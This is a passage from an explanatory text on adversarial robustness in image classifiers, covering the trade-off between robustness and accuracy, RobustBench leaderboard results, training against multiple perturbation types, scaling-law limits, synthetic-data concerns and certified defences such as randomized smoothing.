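Some conflicts between robustness and clean accuracy remain even with unlimited data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using data with the same structure as in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues. One strong feature matches the label with probability p. Many weak features together predict the label almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse their averages.

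Let p be 0.95, and consider inputs whose strong feature indicates class +1 while their weak features indicate class −1. Without an attacker, nearly all of these inputs come from the 5% of class −1 whose strong feature is misleading. With an attacker, they can also come from the 95% of class +1 whose strong feature is correct, because the attacker can change their weak features to indicate class −1. The classifier receives the same kind of input in both situations, so it has to give the same answer.

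A classifier with clean error c therefore has robust accuracy of at most cp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, this limit is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the clean error, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures.

The theorem does not show that photographs have this structure. If the strong feature were always right, p would be 1 and the conflict would disappear. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* that any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual perturbation budget is only 0.031, so two such images cannot be perturbed into the same image. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images therefore exists, though 50,000 examples may not be enough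 to learn one that also works on new images.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) objected to the definition of robustness in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. The usual objective trains a model to give the same output for every perturbation within the budget, even where the true class probabilities change. A model that learned those probabilities perfectly would therefore not count as perfectly robust. They proposed comparing the model's output at each perturbed image with the true probabilities at that image, which removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy for a perfect model.

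In practice, adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with models that had standard training. The table covers the 90 robust models for which the clean accuracy of a standard model with exactly the same architecture was available.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Average loss of clean accuracy | Smallest loss |
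|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 41 | 7.9 points | 2.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 Euclidean | 9 | 4.0 points | 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 10 | 14.0 points | 6.9 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 8.5 points | Gain of 0.4 points |

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust models for the two per-pixel CIFAR benchmarks used additional data, which would probably have helped the standard models too, so the true loss of accuracy on those benchmarks may be larger. The one ImageNet model that gained accuracy may have done so because its training recipe was better than its counterpart's.

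The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The best standard model reached 91.0%. If the theorem's conflict between robustness and accuracy does exist in photographs, most of the early gap must still have had other causes.

### Larger budgets and other kinds of change

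Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3, was at least as accurate at smaller budgets, but its accuracy fell sharply just above 0.3. No defence can work above 0.5, because the attacker can then turn every image a uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 the decline is more gradual. A network that Mądry's group released in 2019 with its *robustness* software library was about 53% accurate under PGD at its training budget of 8/255, and about 18% at 16/255.

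A different kind of budget allows changes that the model was not trained on. A per-pixel budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 each, for a total Euclidean distance of 1.74. A Euclidean budget of 0.5 allows a much smaller total distance, but the attacker can use it all to change a single number by 0.5, sixteen times the per-pixel limit. A budget of 12 for the sum of the absolute changes allows only about 1/255 per number if the attacker spreads it evenly, but it is enough to change twelve numbers from 0 to 1. Each of these three budgets allows some changes that the others do not.

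Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network also resisted Euclidean attacks well. But in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used attacks that do not rely on the network's gradients and found it highly susceptible to Euclidean perturbations and to changes in a few pixels. It did not do much better than rounding each pixel to black or white, which protects very well against many small changes but fails against a few large ones. The network had probably learned something similar, since PGD training did not require more.

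Visible changes are even harder to protect against. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023) tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Talluri (2026) reports in *Auto-ART* that the models did worse than random guessing when each was judged by its worst attack. The strongest settings may account for much of this, but it shows that average performance across attacks is a poor guide to performance against the worst one. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested masks, altered objects, corruptions and changes of style. Adversarial fine-tuning made ResNet-50 networks more robust to changes in structure but not in colour.

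The objective also does not cover inputs that are far from every real image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned a chosen class a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about ten for real images of one class. For the most robust networks, they still varied in about 250.

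Most of the resulting images looked like noise, even for robust networks, but for a network with 71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a few classes gave recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of images. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network cannot become fully robust until this range is about as narrow as it is for people. The correlation supports a link but doesn't show which causes which, since adversarial training could narrow the range as a side effect.

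### Training on several kinds of perturbation

The developer can include several kinds of perturbation in the set S. The inner maximisation is then over perturbations of every allowed kind, and the rest of the min-max problem stays the same. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that training against several kinds at once can conflict with robustness to each kind separately. In a model similar to the one by Tsipras and colleagues, the features that withstand small changes to every pixel are vulnerable to large changes in a few, and vice versa.

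Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) reduced this problem on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. They used perturbation budgets of 0.03 per pixel, 0.5 in Euclidean distance and 12 for the sum of absolute changes.

1. Compute the input gradient once.
2. Use it to take one trial step for each kind of budget, and project each result back into its own budget.
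3. Calculate the loss at the three results and continue from the one where it is highest.

This attack requires three more loss evaluations per step than ordinary PGD. It can also switch between kinds of perturbation while it runs, whereas running three separate attacks and keeping the strongest limits each attack to one kind.

A network trained only on per-pixel attacks was about 51% accurate under those attacks but about 16% accurate when the attacker had the budget of 12. Training with the combined attack gave 47.0% accuracy against all three kinds together, compared with 40.6% for the best earlier method. It lowered per-pixel robustness by two to three points and clean accuracy by about two points. These losses are modest for such a large gain in coverage, but the training still does not cover rotations, colour changes or any other attack the developer left out. Dai and colleagues later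 proposed adding new attacks to the training as they appear. Talluri notes that this gives no guarantee against kinds of attack not yet seen in training.

### The best scores on images

Within the standard budgets, robust accuracy under AutoAttack has risen from 44.04% for the 2017 network to 75.28% for the top CIFAR-10 entry in the RobustBench results that Bunzel compiled in July 2026. That entry had 93.6% clean accuracy. The newest models on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

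In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the network that set this record. They used TRADES with ten-step attacks and weight averaging, on 50,000 real images and 300 million different synthetic ones. The synthetic images came from diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise step by step. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

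*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75.28% without retraining the network. It inserts an operator after each activation function to remove small deviations of a feature from its average. This hardly affects ordinary images but cancels many of the small changes an attacker causes. Since an operator that ignores small changes can also mask gradients, the extra 1.6 points are less certain than the robustness of the original network.

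The leaderboard results that Bunzel used omit the highest ImageNet scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a large vision transformer, AdvXL, on about a billion images from the web. To limit computation, they used images only 84 pixels wide for most of the training, then 38.4 million images at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reached a slightly higher score using synthetic images. The researchers first had to deal with an oscillating loss that led to overfitting, so optimisation problems return at this scale.

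| Dataset and budget | Model | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best network with MeanSparse | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best leaderboard network, with MeanSparse | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Training with synthetic data, 2025 | 71.54% |

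Even at AdvXL's scale, robustness varies greatly with the kind of perturbation. The model had 83.9% clean accuracy. According to the code that Wang, Li and colleagues released, its accuracy was 70.4% under Euclidean attacks and 46.7% under attacks that limit the sum of absolute changes.

### Where scaling is expected to stop

Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far more computation could take CIFAR-10 robustness. They trained over two hundred combinations of model and dataset and fitted the loss with the formula

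L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E remains. Both E and B depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by how closely the statistics of these images match those of real ones.

With good synthetic images, the fit implies that the model and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so with a hundred times more computation, each should be about ten times larger. Bartoldson and colleagues applied this rule using the same amount of computation as an earlier record-setting model, but with a network of 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and more training images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

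The formula puts the highest robust accuracy near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs then available.

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the reason in the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the team tried to classify the attacked versions. Assuming they would classify every other test image correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, the attack had created what looked like a different object, so the people and the network gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

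So part of the remaining error comes from the attack model's false assumption that no change within 8/255 can alter what an image shows. The close match between the two estimates of 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The three people knew the purpose of the study, and they misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so some of their errors came from the images being small and unclear. The scaling prediction extends about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run and assumes that methods stay the same. A better algorithm, which Bartoldson and colleagues call for, could change the constants.

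Larger datasets and models also help against visible changes, though slowly. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that ten times more training data lowered the success rate of its attacks by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on much larger collections.

### Synthetic data close to the test set

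*Rethinking RobustBench*, a 2025 paper by Pan, Tang and colleagues, argues that synthetic data inflates these scores. In a summary of the argument, Pan and Yao, two of the same researchers, say that a very large set of generated images blurs the boundary between training and test data. The record network trained on 300 million synthetic images, or 30,000 for every one of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Some of the synthetic images may be so similar to a test image that the network has in effect trained on it.

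How serious this is depends on where the similarity comes from. If a generator has learned only from the training images, its output can resemble the test images simply because both resemble real photographs of the same ten classes, which is the benefit one would want from more data. The advantage is unfair if anyone used the test set to choose the generator or its images. Even if no one did, the score may overstate how well the method would work on a task that has no comparably good generator.

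Pan and Yao therefore banned synthetic data from their own benchmark, where the best CIFAR-10 result was 50.49%. Their network was also much smaller and trained for far less time than the one that reached 75.28%, so the difference between the two results does not measure the inflation. A fairer test would be to collect new images after the generator was finished and compare how much robust accuracy falls on them for networks trained with and without synthetic data.

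### Empirical and certified robustness

All these scores are only upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Talluri cites an attack that found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. RobustBench focuses on this empirical robustness but also accepts models with proven robustness.

A certified defence gives a lower bound instead. For each certified image, it proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) introduced a widely used method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the most common prediction. If this class has a probability of at least p under the noise, where p is above 1/2, no change with a Euclidean length below

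R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof works because a short shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. It does not depend on gradients or on how well anyone optimised the attack, because it treats the network as a black box. The classifier can only estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Using 100,000 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified for every change shorter than 0.5.

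Euclidean guarantees are poorly suited to per-pixel budgets because they need a large radius to cover one. Covering every perturbation of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of 1.74. For a 224×224 ImageNet image, a budget of only 4/255 requires about 6.1. Other certified methods handle per-pixel budgets directly by bounding how much each layer's output can change. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues certified about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 with a network designed for this. Its clean accuracy was about 55%, far below the 93.6% of the best adversarially trained network.

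The developer therefore has to choose between a high score that a new attack could lower and a much lower score that is proven to hold against every attack within the budget. Bugs in the verification software can make that proof wrong, and Talluri reports that a test suite called SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established verification programs. Even a correct certificate covers only its stated perturbations, so an attacker can still fool a certified network by rotating the image or changing its colours.
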